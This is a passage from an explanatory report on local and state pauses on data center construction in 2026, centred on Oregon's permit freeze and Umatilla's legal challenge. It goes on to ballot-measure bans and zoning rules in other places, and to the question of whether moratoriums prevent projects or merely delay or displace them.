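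DEQ's permits apply on private as well as public land, so the October letter had a much wider effect than the September order. Most hyperscale data centers could not be built anywhere in Oregon without these permits. Kotek needed no new law for the letter because the legislature had already required the permits and put DEQ in charge of issuing them. Cities and counties can still rezone land and issue building permits for data centers, but a developer can do little with those approvals alone.

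The governor also acted much faster than a city or county could have. An Oregon city or county must give 45 days' notice before voting on a moratorium, which lasts 120 days unless extended, according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. The local government must also show a "compelling need" unless the reason is a shortage of public facilities such as water or sewer lines. Those rules don't apply to the governor, whose letter started a pause of almost nine months with no notice or hearing.

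### Which projects can continue

Existing data centers can keep running, and developers who already have the necessary permits can keep building. The pause also does not seem to apply to data centers too small to need a state pollution permit.

DEQ will keep working on pending applications until their draft permits are ready for public comment and then stop, agency spokesperson Antony Sparrow told OPB. The pause therefore causes little or no delay for applications that would not have reached that stage before July 2027.

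This reduces the immediate harm to Umatilla, which has four data center projects. *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* (Megaw, 2026) reports that one is about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another is halfway, and two are under contract. The first project may reach the comment stage well before July, but the two under contract may not.

Amazon's proposed data center near Boardman, in Morrow County, is in a worse position. DEQ opened public comment on its air permit in early September, so the application had already reached the stage at which work now stops. Local residents had sent dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing, and 700 people had signed a petition for one, according to Oregon Rural Action.

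Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, said the pause would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs" and hundreds of permanent ones, and halt billions of dollars in investment. "Eliminate" is too strong if the projects resume after the nine-month pause. It would be accurate if Amazon built them in another state instead, but Kellogg did not threaten that in the statement.

### What Umatilla's declaration does

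Five of Umatilla's six council members voted for the emergency, citing "the threat of widespread financial loss." The council used the emergency to try to bring data centers in, whereas councils in California declare emergencies to keep them out.

The declaration has a legal basis in Oregon's emergency management law, which covers circumstances that threaten widespread financial loss as well as floods and fires. But the usual emergency powers, such as ordering an evacuation or buying supplies quickly, do not help a city that is waiting for someone else to issue a permit. The declaration does not require Kotek or DEQ to do anything.

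In the resolution, the council asks for "immediate reconsideration" of the pause, according to *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) from Heatmap, which covers energy and climate. The resolution also authorizes the city manager to work with other governments and lawyers on a legal challenge. The council could have done both without declaring an emergency, so the declaration mainly drew attention. Heatmap believes Umatilla was the first local government to declare an emergency or threaten legal action over a statewide pause on data center permits.

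City Manager Dave Stockdale argued that the city should not have to wait "until investments are abandoned, jobs are lost, or essential services are compromised." That is a fair reason to object early, but the losses were still forecasts when the council voted.

### What the city could lose

Umatilla officials estimated that the pause would cost the city $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure that developers would have paid for. The lost tax payments would equal roughly $340 a year for each of the city's approximately 7,400 residents.

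The city expected these payments from new development, and staff told the council that budget reserves were healthy. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* that the city manager insists the city is not considering bankruptcy.

The planned spending at risk includes parks, streets and a new police station. Umatilla's voters approved a bond for the station, and property owners repay it through their taxes. The city expected data center developers to help pay for tax relief tied to that bond. The city has no immediate budget shortfall, but if the developers' money arrives late, homeowners could go without the relief until it comes. Megaw reports that the city also expects delays to affect the county and the local school, fire and hospital districts.

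Umatilla's loss depends on what the developers do. If every project resumes in July 2027, delayed only by the length of the pause, the city would have a one-time loss of about $1.8 million of the $2.5 million in annual payments. The city says the effects could last two years or longer, which is plausible if a developer misses a construction season or a date for its power connection. If the developers cancel, the loss would continue every year. The $12 million for water infrastructure is harder to count as a loss, because some of that infrastructure may be needed only if the data centers are built.

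The headline of Udinmwen's article gave $5 billion as the private funding that the pause threatened. The city's lost revenue is a tiny fraction of that amount, so the figure probably refers to what companies would spend on their projects. Much of a data center's cost is computer equipment made elsewhere. Umatilla's later court filing lists $1.2 billion in additional investment under negotiation. The two figures may cover different projects, but neither should be treated as money the city would have received.

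Tax breaks partly explain the gap. Oregon's enterprise zones exempt new business investment from property tax for several years, which has saved data center companies hundreds of millions of dollars. In March 2026, the legislature paused new tax breaks for data centers for a year (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026). A project that has to pay full property tax would bring Umatilla more revenue, so the city would also lose more if that project went elsewhere.

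Officials elsewhere in eastern and central Oregon also felt blindsided and warned that the pause could cost them millions, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). They had made a similar argument during the debate over the pause on tax breaks, when Alexandra Ring, a lobbyist for the League of Oregon Cities, said data centers had helped bring hundreds of living-wage jobs to places such as Prineville, Hermiston and Redmond, according to KTVZ. Even if each data center employs few people, those jobs matter more in a small town than they would in a city the size of Charlotte.

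### The petition to restart the permits

On November 11, Umatilla County and the city petitioned a state circuit court to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026).

Lawyers for the city and county argue that Kotek exceeded her authority. DEQ's rules set out how to evaluate an application, and Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of them. The lawyers say the agency must therefore still judge each application on its merits. They call the pause a "categorical suspension," meaning that it stops applications because of the industry they come from rather than their contents.

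The argument is serious because an agency generally has to follow its own rules until it changes them through the proper procedure, and an Oregon court can compel an agency that has unlawfully refused to act. Kotek's office also said in September that the state lacked the authority to impose a statewide moratorium, a month before she took an action that has almost the same effect on large projects.

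The state can respond that the pause is narrower than a moratorium. Kotek's office describes it as covering certain permits "within the agency's administrative authority." DEQ has not rejected any application under the pause and still drafts permits, and the pause has an end date. A judge may be reluctant to dictate the order of an agency's work when the pause lasts less than nine months.

The petitioners may also have trouble showing that the pause has harmed them yet. Developers apply for most of these permits, and Umatilla's projects may not have reached the comment stage. The city would have a stronger case if it needed to change its own wastewater permit to serve a data center, because the letter stops those applications too.

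Even if the petitioners win, the state commission that writes DEQ's rules could try to pause some permits again by adopting a temporary rule. Oregon law allows such a rule for up to 180 days if the commission finds that waiting would cause serious harm. That finding could also be challenged, but a rule adopted in January could last until July, when the current pause ends.

The petition was still pending in mid-November, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. The dispute could outlast the pause unless a judge acts quickly.

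### Oregon Rural Action and the nondisclosure agreements

Local governments in eastern Oregon are more united about data centers than their residents are. Few people attended Umatilla's meeting on October 20, where two raised concerns about data centers and a third supported the emergency. Mary Cahill, a resident, wondered whether the city had become too reliant on the industry and said she was "concerned (over) how much money we've been spending." Some residents of neighboring Morrow County were also skeptical of further growth, according to OPB's *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback* (2026).

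Nearly two-thirds of likely Oregon voters supported a temporary ban in a poll that OPB commissioned. That support lowers the political risk for Kotek, but a statewide poll doesn't show what people in Umatilla want. The city has a much larger financial stake in data centers than most of Oregon does.

Oregon Rural Action welcomed the permit pause but does not consider it enough. Its policy director, Kaleb Lay, wants new laws on data centers' water and electricity use and on the secrecy around them. The three-year pause the group supports would give legislators more than one session to write those laws. It would also cost places like Umatilla far more than a nine-month pause would, because developers would be less likely to wait.

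In November, the group announced that it had used public records requests to uncover nondisclosure agreements that Amazon had signed with Umatilla, Umatilla County and seven other local governments. The group says the agreements renew automatically every three years and stay in force for five years after someone ends them. Amazon has committed to stop using nondisclosure agreements, but the old ones could keep information from the public for years unless the company also releases local governments from them.

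In a 2017 email, an Amazon representative declined to give Hermiston's city manager data on wastewater unless the city signed one of these agreements. A city has to know what is in the wastewater it treats, so Hermiston could not easily refuse. But if a city signs, its residents have to rely on officials who may not be free to share what they know.

The agreements also make Umatilla's case harder to assess. The city and county want a judge to consider $1.2 billion in investment under negotiation, but the public may be unable to find out who is negotiating, for what or on what terms. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping land deals quiet before they buy, but a much weaker one in keeping an existing data center's water use secret.

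### Hillsboro's pause and Hood River's renewal

Hillsboro, the center of Oregon's technology industry, is just west of Portland and has many data centers. In the spring of 2026, residents learned that companies had secured decades of property tax breaks for their campuses, according to OPB's *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (2026). The legislature's pause on new tax breaks did not stop companies from submitting new projects to local governments.

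Hillsboro's council voted unanimously on July 27 for a 120-day pause on new and expanded data centers and battery storage plants. Pending applications can continue. The council planned to study the effects and amend the city's development code, and it could extend the pause by 120 days, from November 24 to March 24, 2027.

The pause applies to a data center that is a "primary use" of its site. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026), a data center is a primary use if it makes up more than 20% of the site's floor area or original construction value, or takes more than 20% or 20 MW of its electrical capacity. The power test may cover more projects than the council intended. For example, a server room that fills 5% of an office building's floor area would be a primary use if it took 30% of the building's electrical capacity.

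Hood River, a small city on the Columbia about 60 miles east of Portland, gives up almost no revenue by pausing data center development, much less than Umatilla would. No commercial or industrial parcel in the city could hold a standard data center, which needs about 40 acres, according to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*. Walker's *Data center pause renewed* reports that the council adopted the pause because the city's code had no rules for data centers, and renewed it in November. Because Hood River had so little to lose, its renewal is weak evidence that Umatilla could afford to do the same.

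Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, decided against a formal pause. Its commissioners agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging public concern and described the result as "a de facto moratorium." That description is misleading, because the county would still have to approve a data center that met its existing land-use criteria. Until July, Kotek's permit pause is likely to be the bigger barrier to a large project there. The council of North Plains, a small city in the same county, has asked staff to begin work on a permanent ban.

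Oregon has also tried to deal with electricity bills through a 2025 law, the POWER Act, which required regulators to make data centers cover more of the costs they create. Kotek's office credits it with a 29% increase in rates for data centers served by Portland General Electric and lower rates for that utility's other customers. The law applies to investor-owned utilities, so it does not protect customers of the electric cooperative that serves Amazon's data centers around Umatilla.

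### New York's pause on data centers of 20 MW or more

Fifteen states besides Oregon had proposed data center moratoriums in the year before August 2026, but only New York's had passed by then, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by Jefferson Public Radio. New York's moratorium lasts one year and covers new data centers that use 20 MW or more. In February, legislators there had proposed a pause of at least three years.

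| Pause | What it stops | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, state land | New sales, leases, easements and rights-of-way for data centers on state property | September 8, 2026, to July 1, 2027 |
| Oregon, pollution permits | Air and water permits for new or expanding data centers, once a draft is ready for public comment | October 9, 2026, to July 1, 2027 |
| New York | New data centers of 20 MW or more | One year |
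| Hillsboro | New applications for data centers and battery storage as a primary use | 120 days from July 27, 2026, with an option for 120 more |

At half load, a 20 MW data center would use as much electricity in a year as about 8,300 average American homes. New York's threshold therefore covers many data centers much smaller than those Amazon builds in eastern Oregon. It would have applied to both of Charlotte's large campuses, but not to the 12 MW data center uptown. The North Carolina bill for a two-year pause would cover data centers of 100 MW or more.

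New York's megawatt threshold is easier to understand than Oregon's indirect test, because a developer can tell from the planned power use whether the pause applies. In Oregon, the developer has to work out which pollution permits the design needs. But a fixed threshold gives developers an incentive to propose 19 MW data centers or split a larger one into several projects. Oregon's pause could still cover a smaller building if it had enough diesel generators to need a permit.

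If Oregon's legislature passed its own moratorium in 2027, the argument that Kotek exceeded her authority would no longer matter for projects the new law covered. Umatilla would then have to persuade legislators rather than a judge. Legislators could exempt counties that want data centers, which would satisfy the city council but not the residents worried about water and wastewater.

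## The rules, bans and public votes that follow a pause

When a pause runs out, a government can adopt permanent rules, ban data centers, extend the pause or go back to its old zoning. Few governments had reached that point by December 2026, because most pauses began that year and last six to twelve months. Extensions were common among those that had. San Francisco, Charlotte, Imperial County, Hood River and Edmond all extended their pauses.

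No published count shows how often each outcome happens. In April, Bommarito's inventory listed 50 pauses as replaced, expired or rescinded, about a quarter of the 198 adopted. It does not show how many of the 50 were replaced by new rules and how many expired, and it leaves out repeat extensions. GatherGov had counted 25 extensions in 2026 by September, but it follows council meetings, so it can miss pauses that expire without a vote. Permanent bans were rare that summer, when the National League of Cities found three among 76 places. Voters approved several more in November.

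### What the permanent rules contain

The table gives an example of each main type of rule. Two of the seven examples are proposals, because noise and generator limits with specific numbers are harder to find in adopted rules.

| Type of rule | Example | Status | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Sunbury, Ohio: no data centers of 25 MW or more | Adopted by voters, 2026 | Demand on power lines; the scale of the site |
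| Case-by-case permission | Loudoun County, Virginia: a special exception for each new data center | Adopted, 2025 | Whatever problems the particular site raises |
| Distance | Tucson, Arizona: half a mile from homes | Adopted, 2026 | Noise and exhaust |
| Noise limit | San Antonio, Texas: under 50 decibels by day and 45 at night | Proposed | Noise |
| Water threshold | Grove City, Ohio: a public vote on projects using over 500,000 gallons a day | Adopted by voters, 2026 | Strain on the water system |
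| Generator rule | San Antonio: diesel generators inside a ventilated building | Proposed | Noise |
| Financial guarantee | Perry, Ohio: a bond from developers who want tax breaks | Adopted by voters, 2026 | Tax revenue that never arrives |

Tucson's distance requirements are among the strictest. Large data centers there must be at least half a mile from residential property and 1,000 feet from other commercial property under a rule the city council passed almost unanimously on August 5, 2026, the San Antonio Current reported. San Antonio's staff had proposed 500 feet from homes.

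Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment measured at 50 decibels from 500 feet away would be around 36 decibels at half a mile. The drop is smaller near a large campus, where the noise comes from a wide area. A 500-foot setback around one house rules out 18 acres, while a half-mile setback rules out about 500. In a built-up city, a few scattered houses could put most industrial land off limits, so a rule like Tucson's can come close to a ban.

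Such a rule can also be expensive for a city. Under a 2006 Arizona ballot measure, owners can claim compensation when a new land-use law reduces the value of their property, unless the law protects public health and safety. Tucson would have to show that its required distances qualify for this exception, or risk claims from owners who could have built a data center on their land before August.

Under Grove City's rule, voters must approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, use more than 20 MW or take more than 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), Ballotpedia's account of the November results. Han and colleagues estimate that 20 MW of computing equipment with evaporative cooling needs 100,000 to 500,000 gallons a day at peak, so nearly every data center would reach the power threshold before the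 water one. The water threshold is more likely to apply to a bottling plant or a food factory.

Perry, a village east of Cleveland, requires hyperscale developers who want certain tax incentives to take out a bond. The village can claim on the bond if the promised local tax revenue does not arrive. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* that developers must also accept noise limits before they get a tax break. A company that does not seek a tax break can avoid both requirements. Microsoft has already pledged not to seek property tax breaks, so the bond requirement may not apply to the companies best able to afford it.

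Enclosing generators, as San Antonio's mayor suggested, would make them quieter, but their exhaust would still be released outside. Limiting testing hours would reduce air pollution more. Case-by-case permission is the most flexible of these tools because a council can set different conditions for each site. It also means a separate dispute over each project, which may burden a busy council.

### San Antonio's choice to skip the pause

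San Antonio had at least 23 data centers in August 2026 and another 11 or 12 in development. In October 2025, Ric Galvan, who represents the West Side district with the most construction, had asked for a review of their effect on water and infrastructure. In August 2026, he and council members Teri Castillo and Ivalis Meza Gonzalez called for a pause on all data center development in the city.

The council discussed the request on August 25 and chose to work on its development code instead. It took no final vote on the pause or the code changes. Only one other member, Jalen McKee-Rodriguez, supported the pause. Mayor Gina Ortiz Jones said, "I want to see what else we can do ..."

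Jobs were the main argument against a pause. Council member Misty Spears said one large data center can create 4,800 construction jobs. Her figure is about three times the number Virginia's legislative commission found at peak construction on a typical large site, so it may include everyone who works there over several years.

A better argument was that a pause would have started in late November, about six weeks after the council's planned October 15 vote on the new rules. Setting up a building-permit moratorium under Texas law takes about three months, according to the City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026).

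The case for a pause was that developers could keep filing applications while the city wrote those rules. Texas generally judges a project by the rules in force when the developer first applies, so any application filed before the vote could escape the new standards. Galvan wanted to stop development until the rules were in place. But the pause would have taken three months to set up, leaving developers much of the same time to file under the old rules.

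The draft would limit data centers to industrial and commercial districts, keep them out of downtown and require landscape buffers. The 500-foot distance would apply to hospitals, schools, nursing homes and day care centers as well as homes. An industry lobbyist called it too restrictive, while Public Citizen and the Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance said it was not enough. Existing data centers could keep operating even if they did not meet the new standards. It is unclear whether the council kept to its October date.

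### How Monterey Park went from a pause to a ban

Monterey Park, a city just east of Los Angeles, went further than any place had before. The developer HMC StratCap wanted to build a nearly 250,000-square-foot data center in a business park there. Many residents learned of it through word of mouth and social media in late 2025, and hundreds of them packed City Hall in early 2026.

The Monterey Park council approved a 45-day pause while staff drafted a possible ban, according to LAist's *Monterey Park council approves moratorium on controversial data center*. Residents feared noise, air pollution and heavy energy use, and questioned why the developer had chosen a majority Asian and Latino city with many immigrants.

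LAist's *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers* reported that at a later meeting the council voted unanimously to extend the pause to January 2027, to have staff draft an ordinance banning data centers, and to put a ban on the June ballot as an amendment to the city's general plan. City Attorney Karl Berger described these steps as overlapping safeguards.

Each step made up for a weakness in the others. The pause took effect at once, but a court could reject the finding of immediate threat on which it depended. An ordinance did not need that finding, but a later council could repeal it. A ballot measure would take until June, but only another citywide vote could undo it.

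HMC StratCap threatened to sue. Bryan Marsh, an executive there, told the council that the city had given the company "assurances about the viability of data center development" before it bought the site in late 2024. Berger replied that the project did not appear to have a vested right, because the company had filed an application but had no hearing date. California's rule on vested rights supports Berger's view.

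A claim for compensation would also be difficult. The company planned to demolish an office building to make room for the data center, so the land has another use. Marsh asked the city to help find "alternative land uses" for it. The alleged assurances are the company's best argument, but informal encouragement from a city rarely substitutes for a permit. It is unclear whether the company ever sued.

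Monterey Park voters approved the data center ban, Measure NDC, on June 2. The early count showed more than 86% in favor, according to The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* later put the figure at 88%. Monterey Park was the first place in the country to ban data centers by public vote, according to GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation's First to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

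Neighboring Alhambra put its own ban on the November ballot (Gile, 2026, *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*), and voters passed it too. Neither ban applies in the nearby City of Industry, where opponents from the same area were fighting other projects by October, according to LAist's *San Gabriel Valley residents fighting data centers hit a 12-mile-long snag* (2026).

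### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments, including data centers. By Bonatesta's breakdown, the 40 results were:

- 17 bans, of which five were complete and 12 had exceptions or covered only large data centers
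- three six-month pauses, all in Maine
- nine advisory votes, with no legal force
- five refusals to open particular land to data centers, four of them in Wilmington, Ohio
- two requirements for voter approval of large projects
- two votes to adopt zoning in rural Ohio townships
- one financial guarantee, in Perry
- one rejection of a village's negotiating terms with a developer, in Ashville, Ohio

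*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstates the results by saying that voters had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities wherever limits won. Fewer than half of the results were bans, and nearly a quarter were advisory.

Mahoney also reported that 77% of voters rejected data center development. That figure appears to combine the votes from every measure, so a city counts for more than a village. It also describes places where opponents were already organized. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, cites a September count in which citizen petitions had produced 31 of 38 measures.

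The available vote shares show wide margins:

| Date (2026) | Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Port Washington, Wisconsin | Require voter approval for large tax-funded development districts | Passed, 66% to 34% |
| June 2 | Monterey Park, California | Ban data centers | Passed with 88% |
| November 3 | Trenton, Ohio | Ban large data centers | Passed, 80% to 20% |
| November 3 | Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centers | Passed, about 2 to 1 |
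| November 3 | Perry, Ohio | Require financial guarantees | Passed with over 87% |
| November 3 | Wilmington, Ohio | Uphold four rezonings for a data center | Rejected by about 80% |

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Nine communities there passed limits modeled on a proposed state constitutional amendment against data centers of more than 25 MW, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The 25 MW limit is slightly looser than the 20 MW threshold in New York's statewide pause.

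Bonatesta counted three complete bans in Ohio, while Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, named five: Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. Trapnell may have included bans with narrow exceptions.

The votes in Monroe and Sprigg townships were more modest but could matter as much. Neither township had zoning to keep a data center off farmland. A developer there will now need land zoned for a compatible use.

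### What a public vote can stop

A ban works best against a project that has not yet applied for permits. Ohio generally lets owners build under the zoning in force when they applied for a building permit. In Trenton, organizers hope the ban will block an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect a four-building campus already under construction nearby.

Ashville's vote may also do less than its supporters hope. The measure concerned a resolution that set terms for the village's negotiations with the developer, EdgeConneX, although Rogelberg described the vote as blocking a campus already under construction. Rejecting those terms leaves the village without an agreed position but does not by itself revoke a building permit.

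City limits may be a problem for a data center ban in Upper Sandusky, because a city ban does not apply to land outside the city unless the city annexes it. Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas plant just outside the city to sell power to a data center on the next parcel. The company says it would not build or run the data center itself.

Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor, the vice mayor and a third commissioner over their 2025 approval of a Meta data center. A recall does not cancel the approval, but it gives officials elsewhere a strong reason to be careful before they grant one.

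State law can also undo a local ban. West Virginia has barred local data center rules, but a March 2026 law in South Dakota preserves local power to limit or prohibit data centers, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

### Getting a question on the ballot

Residents can usually force a referendum only on a legislative decision, such as a rezoning. Approval of a site plan or building permit generally does not qualify, so residents may have nothing to vote on if existing zoning already allows the project. Opponents in Wilmington could seek a referendum because the council had rezoned four parcels for a $6 billion data center. They needed 1,122 valid signatures and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

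Other petitions failed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the land.

Residents can also use a petition to remove rules they consider too weak. In Mason, Michigan, opponents of the city's new data center ordinance submitted 700 signatures, and the council repealed it 4–2 in March. Mayor Russell Whipple said that waiting for a vote would have suspended the ordinance for five months and left the city unable to act. After the repeal, the council could pass a different ordinance immediately.

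Ohio's proposed statewide amendment missed the 2026 ballot because its backers did not collect 413,487 signatures by July 1. They are now aiming for November 2027 but will probably need more signatures, because Ohio sets the requirement at 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Kasler (2026) reported in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that record turnout in November had made the task harder. If the amendment passes, its 25 MW limit will also apply in towns that want larger data centers.

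## Whether pauses stop construction or move it

A developer who can't build on one site can wait, redesign the project, take it somewhere else or give up. People who follow the industry disagree about which is most common. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) describes local opposition as a significant obstacle to adding computing capacity. Daniel Aldrich, a professor who studies disputes over unpopular facilities, said in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that "developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate." CRE Daily's *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback* reported that some pauses cover places with little data center interest, so those pauses may have no projects to stop.

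If a pause moves a project to the next county, the town avoids the noise but gives up the tax revenue, and its residents may still pay higher electric bills. If the pause stops the project entirely, residents avoid the higher bills too.

### How to measure what a pause prevents

The capacity a pause prevents is what developers had proposed, minus what the pause exempts and what they build elsewhere instead. Building a blocked project elsewhere is called displacement. A project that later resumes on its original site should be counted separately as a delay.

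In this invented example, developers have proposed four data centers totaling 1,000 MW in a county that adopts a one-year pause:

| Invented project | Size | What the developer does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 MW | Builds on schedule, having applied before the pause | Exempt |
| B | 200 MW | Builds in the next county | Displaced |
| C | 250 MW | Waits and starts a year late | Delayed |
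| D | 150 MW | Gives up | Prevented |

Subtracting the exempt and displaced projects from 1,000 MW leaves 400 MW. The pause delays 250 MW of that by a year and permanently prevents the other 150 MW. A reporter could truthfully write in a headline that the county had paused data centers while developers were planning 1,000 MW there.

The result could be too high, because Project D might have failed anyway for lack of a customer or power. It could also be too low, because a developer might see the pause and never propose a project in the county, and the table would not include that project.

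By this measure, Charlotte's pause has prevented 3 MW at most, because the city exempted the other 712 to 912 MW on its list. Martin County's pause also does not cover the Kanner Highway project, the one residents most wanted to stop.

### Pauses where nobody had proposed a data center

In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, Miklian (2026) matched an updated version of Bommarito's inventory against a list of 2,191 data center projects. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had adopted moratoriums or other restrictions. Of those counties, 256 (58%) had no project on the list, 147 had one by the month of their first restriction, and nine had one only afterwards. The order was unclear in the remaining 33.

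Most restricted counties therefore had no known project to lose, but only because counties without projects far outnumber those with them. Among counties with a project, 27% adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of the others. Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers* similarly reports that opposition is more common where data centers already operate.

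The 58% probably somewhat overstates the share of places where nobody planned to build. Miklian's list comes from public sources, and developers often keep a project secret until they have the land. The nondisclosure agreements in eastern Oregon show how long the secrecy can last.

Federal Way, Washington, a city between Seattle and Tacoma, adopted a moratorium when it had no data center proposals to stop. On July 7, 2026, its council added the 12-month moratorium to the agenda and passed it unanimously the same night, according to Federal Way Mirror's *FW city council passes 12-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). "We have not had any interest or any applications at this point," council president Susan Honda said before the vote.

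Residents were worried about plans for a warehouse of just over 1 million square feet on the site of the Wild Waves theme park. The plans showed loading docks on two sides, which a data center would hardly need. Three council members asked Jeff Stock about building a data center on the property, and Honda said the answer was "Absolutely not."

The moratorium covers data centers of more than 1 MW or 4,000 square feet. It has prevented no known capacity, but it served a purpose because the city's code had no rules for data centers. Under Washington's filing-date rule, any that the council wrote after an application arrived might not have applied to it.

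Some towns act early because they fear that developers will move projects there from elsewhere. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch. Harpersville, Alabama, paused for six months after neighboring communities were approached about data centers, although it had received no proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, had no proposal either, but its pause runs through 2031 because local water supplies are limited.

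### What Data Center Watch counts

The most widely quoted totals for disrupted projects come from Data Center Watch, which says it is run by 10a Labs, a consulting firm whose clients want to know the political risks to large data center projects.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | Not available | $98 billion |
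| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The earliest figures come from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. It counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives the first-quarter total, and TechSpot reported the second-quarter total.

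None of these totals measures lost capacity. Delays made up $46 billion of the first $64 billion, or 72%. Data Center Watch also counts a similar proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so the original stays in the blocked total even if the developer builds the replacement. The totals cover all local opposition, including lawsuits and recall elections, and the share due to moratoriums is unknown.

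The dollar values are hard to convert into megawatts. Two of the Virginia projects in the first report come to $10 million per MW, and at that rate $130 billion would be 13,000 MW. The megawatt figure would be much lower if developers included the computers, which can cost more than the building. The $79 million listed for a project in Santa Clara, California, is only what the developer paid for the property.

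Data Center Watch warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, because projects also depend on regulation, utilities and the market. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, also reported that power supply and the aging grid were holding projects back.

According to TechSpot, the 45 projects in the second quarter were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Because the firm looks for opposition, it will tend to find disputed projects first, so this share can't be applied to all American data centers.

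The value of disrupted projects also fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, even as discussion of moratoriums at council meetings rose steeply. Tom's Hardware reported in an October headline that local bans had delayed just three US projects. That is far below Data Center Watch's totals, which should be much higher because they include every kind of opposition, not only bans and pauses.

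Outsiders can't easily check the recent totals because Data Center Watch sells its project-level data. It priced its report for the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500. The first report is free and names all 16 projects, so outsiders can see what happened to some of them.

### What happened to the blocked projects

In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, after residents pressed officials not to approve the rezoning. The proposal accounted for more than three-quarters of the $18 billion in projects that Data Center Watch's first report counted as blocked. In August Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, after securing the mayor's support. If Tract builds the second project at full size, opponents will have moved almost all of the original capacity a short distance rather than stopped it.

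Other developers returned with smaller proposals. DC Blox withdrew a data center of up to 195,000 square feet in Henrico County, Virginia, in November 2024. Three months later it proposed one of 65,000 square feet on a part of the same property that was farther from homes and needed no rezoning. If DC Blox did not build the rest elsewhere, opponents prevented about two-thirds of the original floor area.

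In Santa Clara, the planning commission refused GI Partners a permit in March 2024, but the city council approved the project on appeal that August, after a delay of about five months.

Moving to the next town does not always work. Provident Realty Advisors dropped a $1.3 billion project in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024. Its proposal in neighboring Burns Harbor also met strong opposition that summer, and Provident withdrew its petition there in October. The company said it would revise the plan but had submitted nothing new by March 2025.

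A delay can also end in cancellation. The largest delayed project in the first report was the Digital Gateway, a campus next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. At $24.7 billion, it made up more than half of the delayed total, and both developers have since dropped it. The courts left the county's long-range plan for the area in place, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), so a new developer could still ask for a rezoning there.

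The first report's categories therefore predicted outcomes poorly. A replacement proposal soon followed for most of the investment counted as "blocked," and most of the investment counted as "delayed" was for a project that was never built. It is too early to test the 2026 totals the same way, and they could change just as much.

None of these early cases involved a moratorium. In 2026, pauses were part of the background to several withdrawals, but other causes were present too:

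- Energy Storage Solutions dropped a $19.2 billion campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, after delays, local resistance, investor concerns and talk of a two-year moratorium, according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026). The commissioners voted to return its deposit on the land.
- Natelli Investments withdrew a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina. Rogelberg reported that the developer blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, though residents had also protested. (This is probably the canceled Apex project, which other reports put at 300 MW.)
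- In Citrus County, Florida, the developer withdrew the application that had come in before the county's pause, as Espy (2026), in *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*, reported in June. The pause covered only future projects, so public opposition probably mattered more.
- The owner of a data center site in metro Atlanta now plans to build housing there, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026).

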